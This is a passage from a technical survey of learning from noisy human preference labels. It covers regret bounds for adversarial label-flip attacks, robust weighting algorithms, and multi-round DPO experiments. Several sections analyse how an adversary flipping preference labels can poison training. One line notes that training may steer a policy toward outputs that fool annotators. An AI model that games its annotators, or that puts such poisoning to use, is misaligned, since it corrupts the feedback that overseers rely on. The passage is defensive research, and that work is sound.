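The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.25 for ε = 0.1 and 2.5 for ε = 0.3. As with loss correction, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many rounds to reach a given average regret, and by the martingale argument adaptive queries do not make this worse. But the learner has to know ε, because its reward model would be misspecified if it used the plain logistic link.

### Flips chosen by an adversary

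Suppose a policy's current style wins 50% of comparisons with a fixed reference answer, and a new style would win 90%. The learner tries the new style 20 times, and an adversary relabels every win as a loss, which takes 18 flips on average. A learner that allows only for random noise can then be 99.99% confident that the new style wins less than 37% of the time, so it drops the style permanently. It loses 0.4 in win probability per round. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds up to about 4,000, or more than 200 per flipped label.

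On a fixed dataset, the same 18 flips would hardly matter. If 5,000 comparisons involved the new style, the flips would lower its recorded win rate from 90% to 89.6%. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use a similar fact about DPO with log-linear policies, which is that flipping a label shifts that pair's gradient by β·u, whatever the current parameters. If feature vectors have length at most 1, C flips among n pairs therefore shift the average gradient by at most 2βC/n. This dilution disappears when the learner chooses pairs adaptively, because the wrong labels determine which pairs it compares next.

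A learner that allowed for C = 50 flips would keep trying a style after 20 losses and drop it only when 50 flips could no longer explain its record. This keeps the learner from dropping good styles, but it also means trying each bad one roughly C more times than necessary. With d independent directions to explore, the extra regret is of order dC.

Di and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for linear rewards. Their adversary sees the chosen pair and the correct label before deciding whether to flip it, and may flip at most C labels in total. Simply enlarging the confidence radius ρ to allow for these flips would raise the regret bound to about C√(dT). A flip can move the estimate by about s, which is of order 1 in an unexplored direction, so the learner would have to add about C to ρ. That larger ρ would then multiply the uncertainty in every round, including the many without a flip.

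Their solution is to give labels on uncertain pairs less weight, an approach that He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, had developed for learners that see numerical rewards. Leaving out κ, a round goes as follows:

1. Fit the reward weights θ to all earlier labels by solving λθ + Σ w·[σ(uᵀθ) − o]·u = 0, where o is 1 if the label favours a and 0 otherwise, and w is the label's weight.
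2. Choose the pair with the highest r̂(x, a) + r̂(x, b) + ρ·s.
3. Give the new label the weight w = min{1, τ/s}, where τ is a fixed threshold.
4. Add w·u·uᵀ to V.

Because w·s is never more than τ, C flips add at most τC to the confidence radius. Di and colleagues set τ = √d/C, which makes this addition √d, about as much as the learner already allows for random noise. The price is slower learning. In rounds with reduced weight, s equals w·s²/τ, and the sum of w·s² is still at most about d. These rounds therefore add at most d/τ = C√d to the total uncertainty, and multiplying by ρ ≈ √d gives dC. The full bound is

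(d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithms.

With d = 10 and C = 50, τ is 0.063, so the first comparison in a new direction, where s = 1, gets only 6% of full weight. A new label in that direction gets full weight only after about 470 comparisons. The learner seeks out uncertain pairs but gives their labels the least weight, whereas importance weighting in active learning gives the most weight to pairs that the learner was unlikely to query. Unlike filters that drop suspicious labels, this method doesn't try to detect which labels are wrong, because its weights depend on the pair and not on the label.

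No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Di and colleagues consider d outputs, where one is better than the rest and the rest are tied. Whenever the learner compares the best output with another, the adversary flips just enough labels to make the result look like a coin toss, and it stops after C such comparisons. After Cd/4 rounds, the learner has made Cd/2 picks, two per round, so at least half of the outputs have appeared fewer than C times. If the best output is among them, every result so far has looked like a coin toss, and the learner has already lost reward of order dC. For d = 10 and C = 50, the Cd/4 rounds come to 125.

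The factor 1/κ is partly avoidable for the logistic link. As the learner improves, it mostly compares good outputs with each other, and the link's slope for those pairs is close to its maximum of ¼. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues estimates the slope for each pair, which removes κ from the term that grows with √T. κ remains in the corruption term because the adversary can choose to flip labels only on lopsided pairs, where the slope is small.

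### When nobody knows how many labels are wrong

The threshold τ depends on C, which developers rarely know. Di and colleagues replace C with a guess, C̄. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If the true number is higher, the theorem only bounds regret by a multiple of T, which is trivially true.

Guessing C̄ = √T doesn't worsen the regret rate, because dC̄ is then the same size as d√T. This guess protects against 100 wrong labels in 10,000 (1%), but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that a learner with near-optimal regret on clean labels can't also keep regret sublinear against larger numbers of wrong labels.

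Learners can adapt to an unknown C if the adversary has to act before seeing the learner's choice. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes such results for numerical rewards. If contexts are independent draws from one distribution, regret is of order d√T + d^1.5·C, and the learner doesn't need to guess C. The paper extends this bound to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where each context depends on the one before. This assumption about the adversary is less natural for preference labels, because annotators read both outputs before labeling them.

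### The same flip rate, very different regret

Random flips at a 10% rate reverse about 0.1T labels, so the adversarial bound also applies, with C = 0.1T. That bound is then at least 0.1·dT, which is linear in T. For the same labels, the modified link gives a bound of d√T/(0.8κ).

The adversarial bound is so much worse because it has to cover every way of placing the flips. Suppose people prefer the best of ten outputs to each of the others 60% of the time, and the others are tied. Random flips at 10% lower the recorded share from 60% to 58%. The learner can still detect the difference, but it needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons. An adversary can instead reverse one in six of the best output's wins and none of its losses, which takes flips in at most 10% of rounds on average. The best output's recorded share then falls to exactly 50%, so all ten outputs look identical however long the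 learner continues. A preference of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, so a learner choosing at random loses 0.73 per round over its two picks, or 7,300 in 10,000 rounds.

Annotators who tend to overlook whatever makes the best output better will mislabel the same comparisons as the adversary, without intending to. Even an accurate overall error rate therefore doesn't determine whether regret grows like √T or like T.

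### Several imperfect sources

Flip counts are an awkward way to describe annotators who are slightly biased on many pairs. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the total error in each source's preference probabilities. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy once each, and M sources, such as annotators or automatic judges, label the pair. For each source, the differences between its probability of preferring the learner's output and the true probability add up to at most ω over the K episodes. A source whose bias towards long answers shifts this probability by 5 percentage points in each of 1,000 episodes contributes 50 to its total.

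Under this definition, random flips that the link doesn't include also count as imperfection. A 10% flip rate turns a preference of 0.80 into 0.74, a deviation of 0.06 that adds up to 600 over 10,000 episodes. With the modified link, the deviation is zero.

Shi and colleagues measure regret in the policy's probability of winning against the reference, so total regret is at most K. When the learner knows how its actions lead to outcomes, as it does when generating text, their algorithm's regret is of order √(K/M) + ω, multiplied by the number of reward features. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, up to constants and logarithms. Adding sources reduces the √(K/M) term because the noise in M independent labels averages out, but it doesn't reduce ω, since all the sources may share the same bias.

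The proof for ω uses two outputs. One beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K, and the other with probability ½. Every source labels every pair at random, which stays within the budget. The labels then contain no information about which output is better, so the learner picks the wrong one half the time. With K = 10,000 episodes and ω = 50, the better output's advantage is 0.005 per episode, and the learner's total regret is 25.

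Averaging all the labels and ignoring their imperfection can be far more costly. Shi and colleagues describe a problem in which a learner that does this, with confidence limits that allow only for random noise, has regret of at least the order of min{ω√K, K}. For the key step they rely on earlier work about corrupted linear bandits and don't prove it themselves. With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, the results are:

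| Sources (M) | Lower bound for any learner | Weighted learner | Unweighted pooling, worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 50 | 70 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 | 5,000 |

An average deviation of half a percentage point can thus cause the unweighted learner to incur half of the maximum possible regret. Beyond K/ω² = 4 sources, the shared bias outweighs the random noise, and buying more labels for each pair helps little. Pooling doesn't help in the last column because it makes the learner more certain of a biased estimate. The true preferences may then lie outside its confidence limits, and the optimistic learner keeps selecting outputs that look good only because of the bias. The earlier example, in which 18 flips caused a regret of 4,000, shows that the damage can even exceed ω√K.

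Shi and colleagues' algorithm uses weights like those of Di and colleagues. A pair gets less weight when plausible reward models disagree about it, regardless of who labeled it, so the algorithm never identifies unreliable annotators. It needs a guess for ω, and the guarantee again fails to hold if the guess is too low.

When a learner such as a robot must also discover how its actions affect the world, the regret bound gains a term that grows with √K, even if every source is perfect. This term doesn't shrink with M, because additional annotators label the same behaviour and show the robot nothing new. Imperfect labels also do more harm in this setting, because they change the policy and therefore the situations in which the robot collects data. The bound reflects this by multiplying ω by a larger factor.

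### When the worst outcomes matter most

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study learners that maximise the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. Against an adversary with C flips, their algorithm's regret over K episodes is of order

(d/κ)·√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

For α = 0.05, random noise adds 4.5 times as much regret as it would for a learner that maximises the ordinary average, and adversarial flips add 20 times as much. The objective gives outcomes in the worst 5% a weight of 20 and all others a weight of zero, so the average weight is still 1. Random errors are spread over all outcomes, so this average limits their effect. An adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons that affect the worst outcomes, where every error has a weight of 20.

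Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem with nine possible strategies, using α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 flips. Under four kinds of attack, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700. A version that widened its confidence limits but weighted all labels equally had about twice as much, between 5,367 and 5,505. A third learner, which made no allowance for flips, sometimes had lower regret than either. Its confidence limits were narrower, so it explored less, and the attacks didn't always do enough harm to outweigh that advantage. Protection against the worst case therefore increases regret when the actual errors are mild. With 80 flips, however, the third learner's limits failed to contain the true reward in all ten trials.

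### Uninformative comparisons without any wrong labels

Optimism can also fail with clean labels if it's applied to the wrong uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines VPO, which draws both outputs from the current policy and favours outputs that might be much better than a fixed baseline.

Their example has three outputs. Output 0 is the baseline and has a reward of 1, while outputs 1 and 2 have a reward of 0. If the first comparison is between 1 and 2, its label gives no information about how they compare with 0. Both might be much better, so the optimistic policy generates them almost exclusively and compares them with each other again. Those labels can't reduce the uncertainty about output 0. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy loses at least ½ per round for exp(r_max/β)/2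 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward considered possible. This is about 11,000 rounds if r_max is 10 times β, and about 240 million if it is 20 times β.

Comparing each new output with one from a fixed reference policy solves this problem but creates another. Suppose the reference nearly always writes an output with reward 0, and two better outputs have rewards of 10 and 8. These lose to the reference once in 22,000 and once in 3,000 comparisons, respectively, so the labels hardly distinguish them. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, telling the two apart takes roughly 700 times as many labels, because mistaken losses far outnumber real ones. Shi and colleagues also use a fixed reference, but their measure of regret barely reflects this failure because it counts wins against the reference, and both outputs almost always win.

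Li and Yan propose drawing one output each from the current and previous policies, and measuring uncertainty relative to the current policy. They prove that regret then grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small. The proof assumes clean Bradley-Terry labels, no prompts, and a short list of possible outputs.

### What language models lack

Regret counts every poor output that annotators see during training, while developers usually care about the final policy. Low regret still helps them, because a policy picked at random from the run has an expected loss equal to the average regret per round. But developers might accept many poor comparisons during training to get a better final policy.

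The algorithms also search all possible outputs for the most promising pair or policy and update after every label, whereas language-model developers usually sample from the policy and wait for a batch of labels. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) allows for both delayed and wrong labels, but only for a finite set of outputs with linear rewards.

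Linearity is the most restrictive assumption. Suppose a reward model computes its score from d = 4,096 fixed features. Even if we ignore κ and constants, d√T is less than T only after d², or about 17 million, comparisons, and dC is less than T only if fewer than one label in 4,096 is wrong. Shi and colleagues give a version of the bound for general reward functions, which replaces d with a measure of how often the learner's predictions can still be far off on new inputs. This measure can be enormous for neural networks.

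The theorems also require a known link function, so if some labels are flipped at random, the flip rate must be known too. A corruption budget avoids this requirement, but realistic budgets are too large. The lowest noise estimate that Pan and colleagues obtained for a public preference dataset was 1.4%. At that rate, 10,000 labels would include 140 wrong ones, more than the 100 that a guess of √T covers.

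Shi and colleagues' budget ω must also hold whatever policies the learner runs. That is plausible if annotators misjudge a few unusual outputs that the policy soon stops producing. But if training steers the policy towards outputs that fool annotators, every episode adds to the total deviation. ω then grows in proportion to the number of episodes K, and the theorem no longer rules out regret that also grows in proportion to K.

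## Do policy drift and label noise make each other worse in practice?

Each can make the other worse, but no published experiment appears to have measured by how much. A policy that improves or settles on one style writes pairs that are harder to tell apart, so annotators may make more mistakes. Those mistakes change the policy, which changes the next round's pairs. The closest experiment followed flipped labels through three rounds of training and found the largest losses in the last round, but it had no comparison with fixed queries. Fresh labels still usually improved the policy, although most experiments that showed this used error-free labels.

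### Why a better policy can be harder to judge

Suppose an annotator sees the true reward difference between two outputs plus a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the *ABC-Align* simulation. If the rewards of a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the annotator picks the worse output in a share

arctan(0.5/(s√2))/π

of pairs. This is 11% for s = 1, 20% for s = 0.5 and 30% for s = 0.25. The annotator is equally careful in all three cases, but the outputs have become more alike. Most of the extra mistakes are on pairs where the choice matters little: the error rate nearly triples, while the average reward lost per comparison only goes from 0.03 to 0.06.

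A policy can narrow in this way without getting better. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of outputs written by a policy with pairs from other models. The two outputs in the policy's own pairs were much more similar, which Shen and colleagues argue makes them harder for a reward model to rank.

Drift can also make judging easier. A weak policy may write two answers so muddled that annotators can only guess between them, while a better policy may write one that works and one that doesn't. Annotators also gain experience. Developers can keep the outputs different by mixing policies. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They were concerned that training would make the outputs less diverse, so they showed crowdworkers outputs from several stages of training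 at once.

### Accuracy over successive rounds

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three phases. The first used a model without preference training, the second used a reward model to pick the best sample, typically out of 16, and the third used policies trained with RLHF, which they updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Their final reward model, trained on all three sets, predicted 74% of held-out labels from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

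Pairs closer in reward could explain this decline. If every pair in a phase had the same reward difference and the reward model always ranked the two outputs correctly, 74% accuracy would imply a difference of 1.05 and 67% a difference of 0.71. The same decline would also occur if the pairs stayed the same and annotators flipped an additional 15% of labels. The reward model may also have fit the newest outputs less well, since the last phase supplied only 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, against 44,000 and 52,000 in the first two.

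Bai and colleagues attribute a similar decline among high-scoring outputs to closer scores, subtler differences and fewer examples. They think their crowdworkers' quality probably improved during the project, which is evidence against a rising flip rate. They also excluded every comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest preference strength. This probably removed many near-ties, so accuracy on all the comparisons the crowdworkers saw may have been lower.

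Meta's developers recorded the strength of each preference when they trained the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Over 14 weekly batches, as the policy improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure". On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model's accuracy depended strongly on these ratings:

| Annotator's rating | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|
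| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

If 20% of all comparisons moved from the top category to the bottom one, overall accuracy would fall by about 5 points even if the annotators and the reward model stayed the same. Annotators also agreed more often on distinct pairs. The ratings are better evidence than accuracy alone that pairs became closer, but they don't show how many labels were mistakes.

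In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a fixed reward model labelled pairs of outputs from a Llama 3 policy. It always marked the output it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no annotator errors. The policy's implicit rewards predicted 54–55% of these labels on the pairs where those rewards differed least and 61–63% on the pairs where they differed most. Accuracy can therefore be low on close pairs without annotator errors, so falling accuracy is weak evidence of rising noise.

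The close pairs were still the most useful for training. A policy trained on the pairs with the smallest differences kept improving over several rounds, while one trained on random pairs improved little or not at all. This advantage may disappear if annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. There is also some evidence that fitting weak preferences too closely is harmful. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed dataset to compare two versions of a method that learns how strong each preference is. The version that was better at fitting weak preferences predicted held-out labels more accurately, but the version that emphasised strong preferences produced better responses.

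Repeated labels would help separate these explanations. Ziegler and colleagues had five labellers answer 5% of their queries. If developers did this in every round and accuracy fell while agreement between labellers stayed stable, that would point to the reward model. A fall in agreement would point to closer pairs or more labelling mistakes.

### When an automatic labeller stops being right

Some methods replace annotators with a fixed rule. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats a human-written answer as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser. This rule is reasonable for a weak policy, but a good policy will sometimes write the better answer. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, had GPT-4o-mini compare the two answers and found that the policy's was at least as good about 30% of the time.

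This puts the rule's error rate at up to 30%, depending on how many of those cases were ties. The share was about the same in every round, so the experiment doesn't show errors increasing with further training. The automatic judge may also overrate the model's answers. In one example, the prompt is for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. In the human-written answer, the assistant says it can't buy or review clothes, while the model describes a blouse it never bought. Yang and colleagues count the model's answer as better. In their method, a stronger model picks the winner again in each round, which removes the outdated rule but makes training depend on that model's judgement.

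An automatic verifier can also produce more wrong labels without becoming less accurate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses iterative DPO for mathematical reasoning, in which the policy writes N answers to each question and a verifier sorts them into winners and losers. As N grows, the policy is more likely to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, especially on hard questions.

Suppose the verifier passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. The policy is right 50% of the time on half of the questions and 0.1% of the time on the other, harder half. For each question with at least one pass and one fail, training uses a random passing answer as the winner. With N = 2 sampled answers per question, about 5% of these winners are wrong. With N = 64, 31% of them are wrong, because many of the hard questions now have a passing answer, and about 90% of those answers are wrong.

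Now suppose training raises the policy's accuracy on the easy half to 99.9% but doesn't help on the hard half. Most easy questions no longer produce a failing answer, so they drop out of the training data. With N = 64, the share of wrong winners rises to 81%, although the verifier's error rates haven't changed.

### How noisy are public preference datasets?

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to obtain the noise estimates given earlier, which ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's high-confidence predictions, and each estimate is the fraction of samples it flagged.

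Besides the checking model's own mistakes, the definition of a sample may affect the result. Pan and colleagues' method scores one response at a time, and they list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. This is about twice the 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe collecting, so the check probably treated each response separately. But a good response can lose to an even better one, and its label then looks wrong when the response is judged alone.

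This effect can be large. Suppose the better response always wins, and response quality has the same distribution for every prompt. A response better than 70% of the others then wins 70% of its comparisons. A checker given the exact quality of each response, but only one response at a time, would predict a win for every response in the top half. Its predictions would be wrong for 25% of responses on average, even though all the labels are right.

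The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses, such as helpfulness or severity, for the three datasets with low estimates, while the two with high estimates, HH-RLHF and SHP, consist of comparisons. Whether the annotators were people or language models matters less, since people labelled both HelpSteer, with an estimate of 3.6%, and SHP, with 48%.

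Other evidence about Anthropic's data is just as hard to interpret. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspect the sample was unrepresentative. The two groups would agree 63% of the time if each independently picked the majority's choice 75.5% of the time. Agreement alone can't show how much of the remaining 24.5% comes from differing preferences and how much from error.

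A single estimate of a dataset's flip rate also hides any change between rounds. Bai and colleagues' data span policies of very different quality, and the flip rate may differ among them. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue in *HelpSteer2* that preference datasets need updating as language models become stronger.

### Following a wrong label into the next round

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain a worked example, and examples make no difference to quality. Among 500 random pairs, about 90 contrast an answer that has an example with one that doesn't. Wrong labels lead the reward model to misjudge the value of an example by 0.1, which can easily happen with 90 comparisons. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective changes the odds of including an example by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The next round then looks like this:

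| Error in round 1 | Answers with an example in round 2 | Pairs out of 500 that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples overrated by 0.1 | 23% | 178 |
| Examples underrated by 0.1 | 4% | 38 |

Overrating responses that contain examples makes the policy use examples more often, so the next round has about twice as many comparisons that can reveal the mistake. Underrating them cuts the number of such comparisons by more than half. Fresh labels therefore tend to correct random errors that favour an uncommon feature but leave errors against it uncorrected. If training makes an overrated feature nearly universal, new comparisons also stop testing it.

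The error does more damage if each round measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. If the reward model keeps underrating answers that contain examples by 0.1, the odds that an answer contains one fall by a factor of e in every round. After three rounds, only 0.6% of answers contain an example, and 5 or 6 of 500 pairs compare an answer that has one with an answer that doesn't. With a fixed reference policy, the same error would keep the share of answers with examples at 4%.

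Fresh labels don't correct mistakes that annotators make consistently. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, summarisation policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to ones written by people, but not to a simple baseline that copies the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. They point out that copying is an easy way to be accurate, so rewarding it wasn't necessarily a mistake. A clearer example comes from Anthropic, whose crowdworkers often preferred responses containing broken web links. If training makes such links more common, the same crowdworkers will still prefer them when asked again.

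### Flipped labels over several rounds

Most flip-rate experiments with language models have only one round. Chowdhury and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, flipped labels in fixed datasets. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proposes learning a weight for each label and reports gains over several robust versions of DPO at medium and high noise. Such experiments can show how flips affect a model trained on fixed pairs, but not what happens when that model writes the next pairs.

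Pan and colleagues examined how label noise affects the policy as well as the reward model. They flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, trained several reward models on the result and used each to train a policy. Their own method, which leaves out suspicious labels, reduced the squared error of the predicted rewards by 36% compared with ordinary reward-model training. The policy's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for a Qwen model and from 0.953 to 0.965 for a Llama model. On the FFT benchmark, the Qwen model's score rose from 0.217 to 0.268. A large improvement in the reward model can thus have a small or moderate effect on the policy. The policies didn't supply new pairs for labelling, so errors could not build up over rounds.

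Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, varied the flip rate over three rounds of DPO. They started with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the current policy wrote new answers, a larger reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue flipped a set share of the resulting labels. GPT-4.1 nano then compared the trained policy with the model as it was before preference training. The trained policy won this often:

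| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

Without added flips, the policy improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved in round 2 and got worse in round 3. Compared with no added flips, flipping 10% of labels lowered performance by 1.4 points in round 1 and 4.2 in round 3, and flipping 30% lowered it by 5.2 and 10.7 points. Fu and Xue conclude that repeated training accumulates and amplifies noise.

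But the gap between policies trained on noisy and clean labels can widen even if no error is passed on or amplified. At a flip rate of 50%, for example, the labels contain no information, so the policy trained on them should stay near 50% while the one trained on clean labels keeps improving.

Random flips weaken a preference signal by a factor of 1 − 2ε. As a rough comparison, suppose they reduce the policy's lead over 50% by the same factor. With 10% flips, this predicts win rates of 56.6%, 59.6% and 61.1% in the three rounds. The policy did about as well as predicted in round 1 and better in round 2, but fell 1.4 points short in round 3. At the other flip rates, the round 3 shortfall was between 1.0 and 2.4 points. If each win rate comes from the 1,000 prompts in the main test set, its sampling error is about 1.6 points. The shortfalls are therefore weak evidence of extra harm in round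 3, and most of the widening gap can be explained by the same proportional loss applied to a growing lead.

The source of the labels and the reference policy also changed between rounds, along with the policy being trained. Human annotators supplied the original labels in round 1, so even the 0% run probably started with some mistakes. A reward model supplied the labels in later rounds. Each round of ordinary iterative DPO used the previous round's policy as the reference for the KL penalty.

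Fu and Xue's remedy uses a weighted average of all earlier policies as the reference. After three rounds, this raised the win rate by 6.9 points without added flips, by 8.7 points with 10% of labels flipped, and by 5.7 points with 30% flipped. Averaging therefore seems to stabilise repeated training whether or not labels are wrong. Robust DPO, which corrects for flips, reached a win rate of 65.9% with 10% of labels flipped. This was higher than the win rate of ordinary iterative DPO without added flips, perhaps because robust DPO also allowed for mistakes in the human labels.

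Repeated training can go wrong even with error-free labels. When developers train a policy against a fixed reward model, true reward typically rises at first and then often falls, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of training in which a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses in place of annotators. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts and trained a small language model for 6,000 steps against a new, much smaller reward model.

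The safest choice was to restart every round from the pre-RLHF model. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had exploited a bad reward model, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. This resembles the example with a moving reference policy, although the initial error came from an imperfect reward model rather than wrong labels. Wolf and colleagues didn't vary the flip rate, so their experiment can't show whether restarting also limits the damage from noise.

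### What fresh labels bought

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, continuing to collect labels during training helped with summarisation but not with the style tasks, possibly because the style tasks needed few labels. When all the labels for the style tasks were collected at the start, a policy trained on 20,000 did only about as well as one trained on 5,000. Summarisation used 60,000 labels, and the policy trained on a fixed set often wrote inaccurate summaries.

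Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh labels help when the size of the dataset is held constant. They trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from their first phase and another using about 15,000 from each of the three phases, with otherwise identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A third of its labels came from the phase in which the reward model was least accurate, so labels that are hard to predict can still be worth collecting. Some of the benefit could have come from better crowdworkers, since the group changed during the project.

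*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert et al., 2024) compared fixed and fresh queries on several tasks, including writing 50-word texts that contain as many of 30 given words as possible. On the tasks with known rewards, each method could use 2,600 to 5,600 error-free labels. Collecting some of these during training worked better than collecting all of them at the start. Even with 50,000 labels collected at the start, policies earned less reward than those with fresh labels.

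In their own method, a reward model learns from the fresh labels and then labels many more pairs for the policy. The reward model needed new labels to stay accurate on the policy's latest outputs. Without them, it would mislabel new pairs as the policy drifted, even if the old labels were correct, because what it learned from the old pairs would no longer hold.

More rounds can improve results but also make responses longer. Shen and colleagues used an existing reward model to rank responses to the same set of prompts. Replacing other models' responses with the policy's own raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automatic judge, from 16.4% to 25.2%. The average response also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and the win rate adjusted for length rose by only 2.9 points. With the same total number of pairs, more and smaller rounds gave better results but made responses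 even longer. Shen and colleagues suspect that the DPO loss partly causes the added length, because it forces the policy to separate very similar responses.

Wolf and colleagues found that four rounds reduced overoptimisation, although most methods gained little after the third. The best reward model was trained on all the labels collected so far. It did better partly because it had more data, but a reward model trained on only the newest labels also did much better than the one from round 1. If some labels were wrong, keeping them all would also give random flips a chance to average out, but it would preserve any systematic mistakes from early rounds.

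The timing of labels may matter as well. Yang, Cui and colleagues got better results by spending more of the labelling budget in early rounds than in late ones. Noisy annotators would be another reason to do this, since later pairs tend to be closer and early mistakes have more rounds in which to affect the policy. But Yang, Cui and colleagues used labels without errors, so their experiment doesn't test that argument.

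### The experiment that would measure the interaction

Measuring whether drift and noise make each other worse takes four groups of training runs. Two groups use pairs from the starting policy throughout, and the other two collect new pairs from the current policy. Within each kind, one group has accurate labels and the other has a fixed share of them flipped. All runs need the same number of labels, the same amount of training and the same rule for choosing the reference policy. Someone then measures each final policy's true reward or win rate. For example:

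| | Accurate labels | 20% flipped | Cost of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Fresh pairs | 70% | 61% | 9 points |

In these invented results, label flips lower performance by 5 more points when the policy generates its own queries, and this difference is the interaction. Fresh pairs would still be better at both noise levels, and an interaction would mean only that noise removes part of their advantage.

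The answer can depend on the scale used to measure the loss from flipped labels. If flips lowered the win rate from 60% to 52% with fixed pairs and from 90% to 84% with fresh ones, the loss would be smaller with fresh pairs (6 points rather than 8). But if the win rates were converted to reward differences with the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss would be larger with fresh pairs (0.54 rather than 0.33). Reward differences are probably the better scale because win rates become compressed near 100%.

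An interaction between drift and noise could arise because wrong labels cause harm through the queries they lead to, or just because later pairs are closer and so more sensitive to label flips. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment could add a group in which each run trains on pairs generated by another run's policy, with its own independent flips. These pairs would drift in the same way but wouldn't respond to the run's own wrong labels. If noise did less damage in this group than in runs that generated their own pairs, the feedback loop would be responsible for the difference.

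The experiment can't show whether drift increases labeling mistakes, because it uses a constant flip rate. Testing this would require a simulated annotator that errs more often on close pairs, and a record of its error rate in every round. A study with real annotators would need pairs with known answers at each level of difficulty.

Detecting small interactions also takes many runs. If the standard deviation between random seeds is 2 points, detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% probability takes about 5 runs in each of the four groups. Detecting a 2-point interaction, about the size of the unexplained shortfall in Fu and Xue's third round, takes about 31 runs per group.

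Existing studies each cover part of the design:

| Study | Varied drift? | Varied noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes, fixed or fresh pairs | No, human labels |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes, equal-sized datasets | No, human labels |
| Singhal and colleagues | Yes, equal label budgets | No, error-free labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, source of pairs and number of rounds | No, reward-model labels |
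| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, one to four rounds | No, error-free labels |
| Chowdhury and colleagues; Xu and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Fu and Xue | Partly, three rounds but no run with fixed pairs | Yes, 0% to 70% |

Combining results from different rows wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because the models, tasks and labellers differ. Fu and Xue would have needed only one more set of runs, with three rounds of training on pairs from the starting policy at each flip rate. Many robotics experiments, including those that test filters, also flip labels while the policy keeps generating queries, but they generally compare learning methods rather than fresh and fixed pairs.

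## How do filters decide which preference labels to discard?

Most filters discard the labels that a partly trained reward model predicts worst. This works well when annotators make random mistakes on pairs with a clear answer. It doesn't catch mistakes on close pairs, where either label is plausible, or mistakes that annotators make consistently, because the reward model learns to predict them. Filtering also requires a fairly good reward model to start with, and with too few labels it can give worse results than not filtering.

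### Why a large loss suggests a mistake

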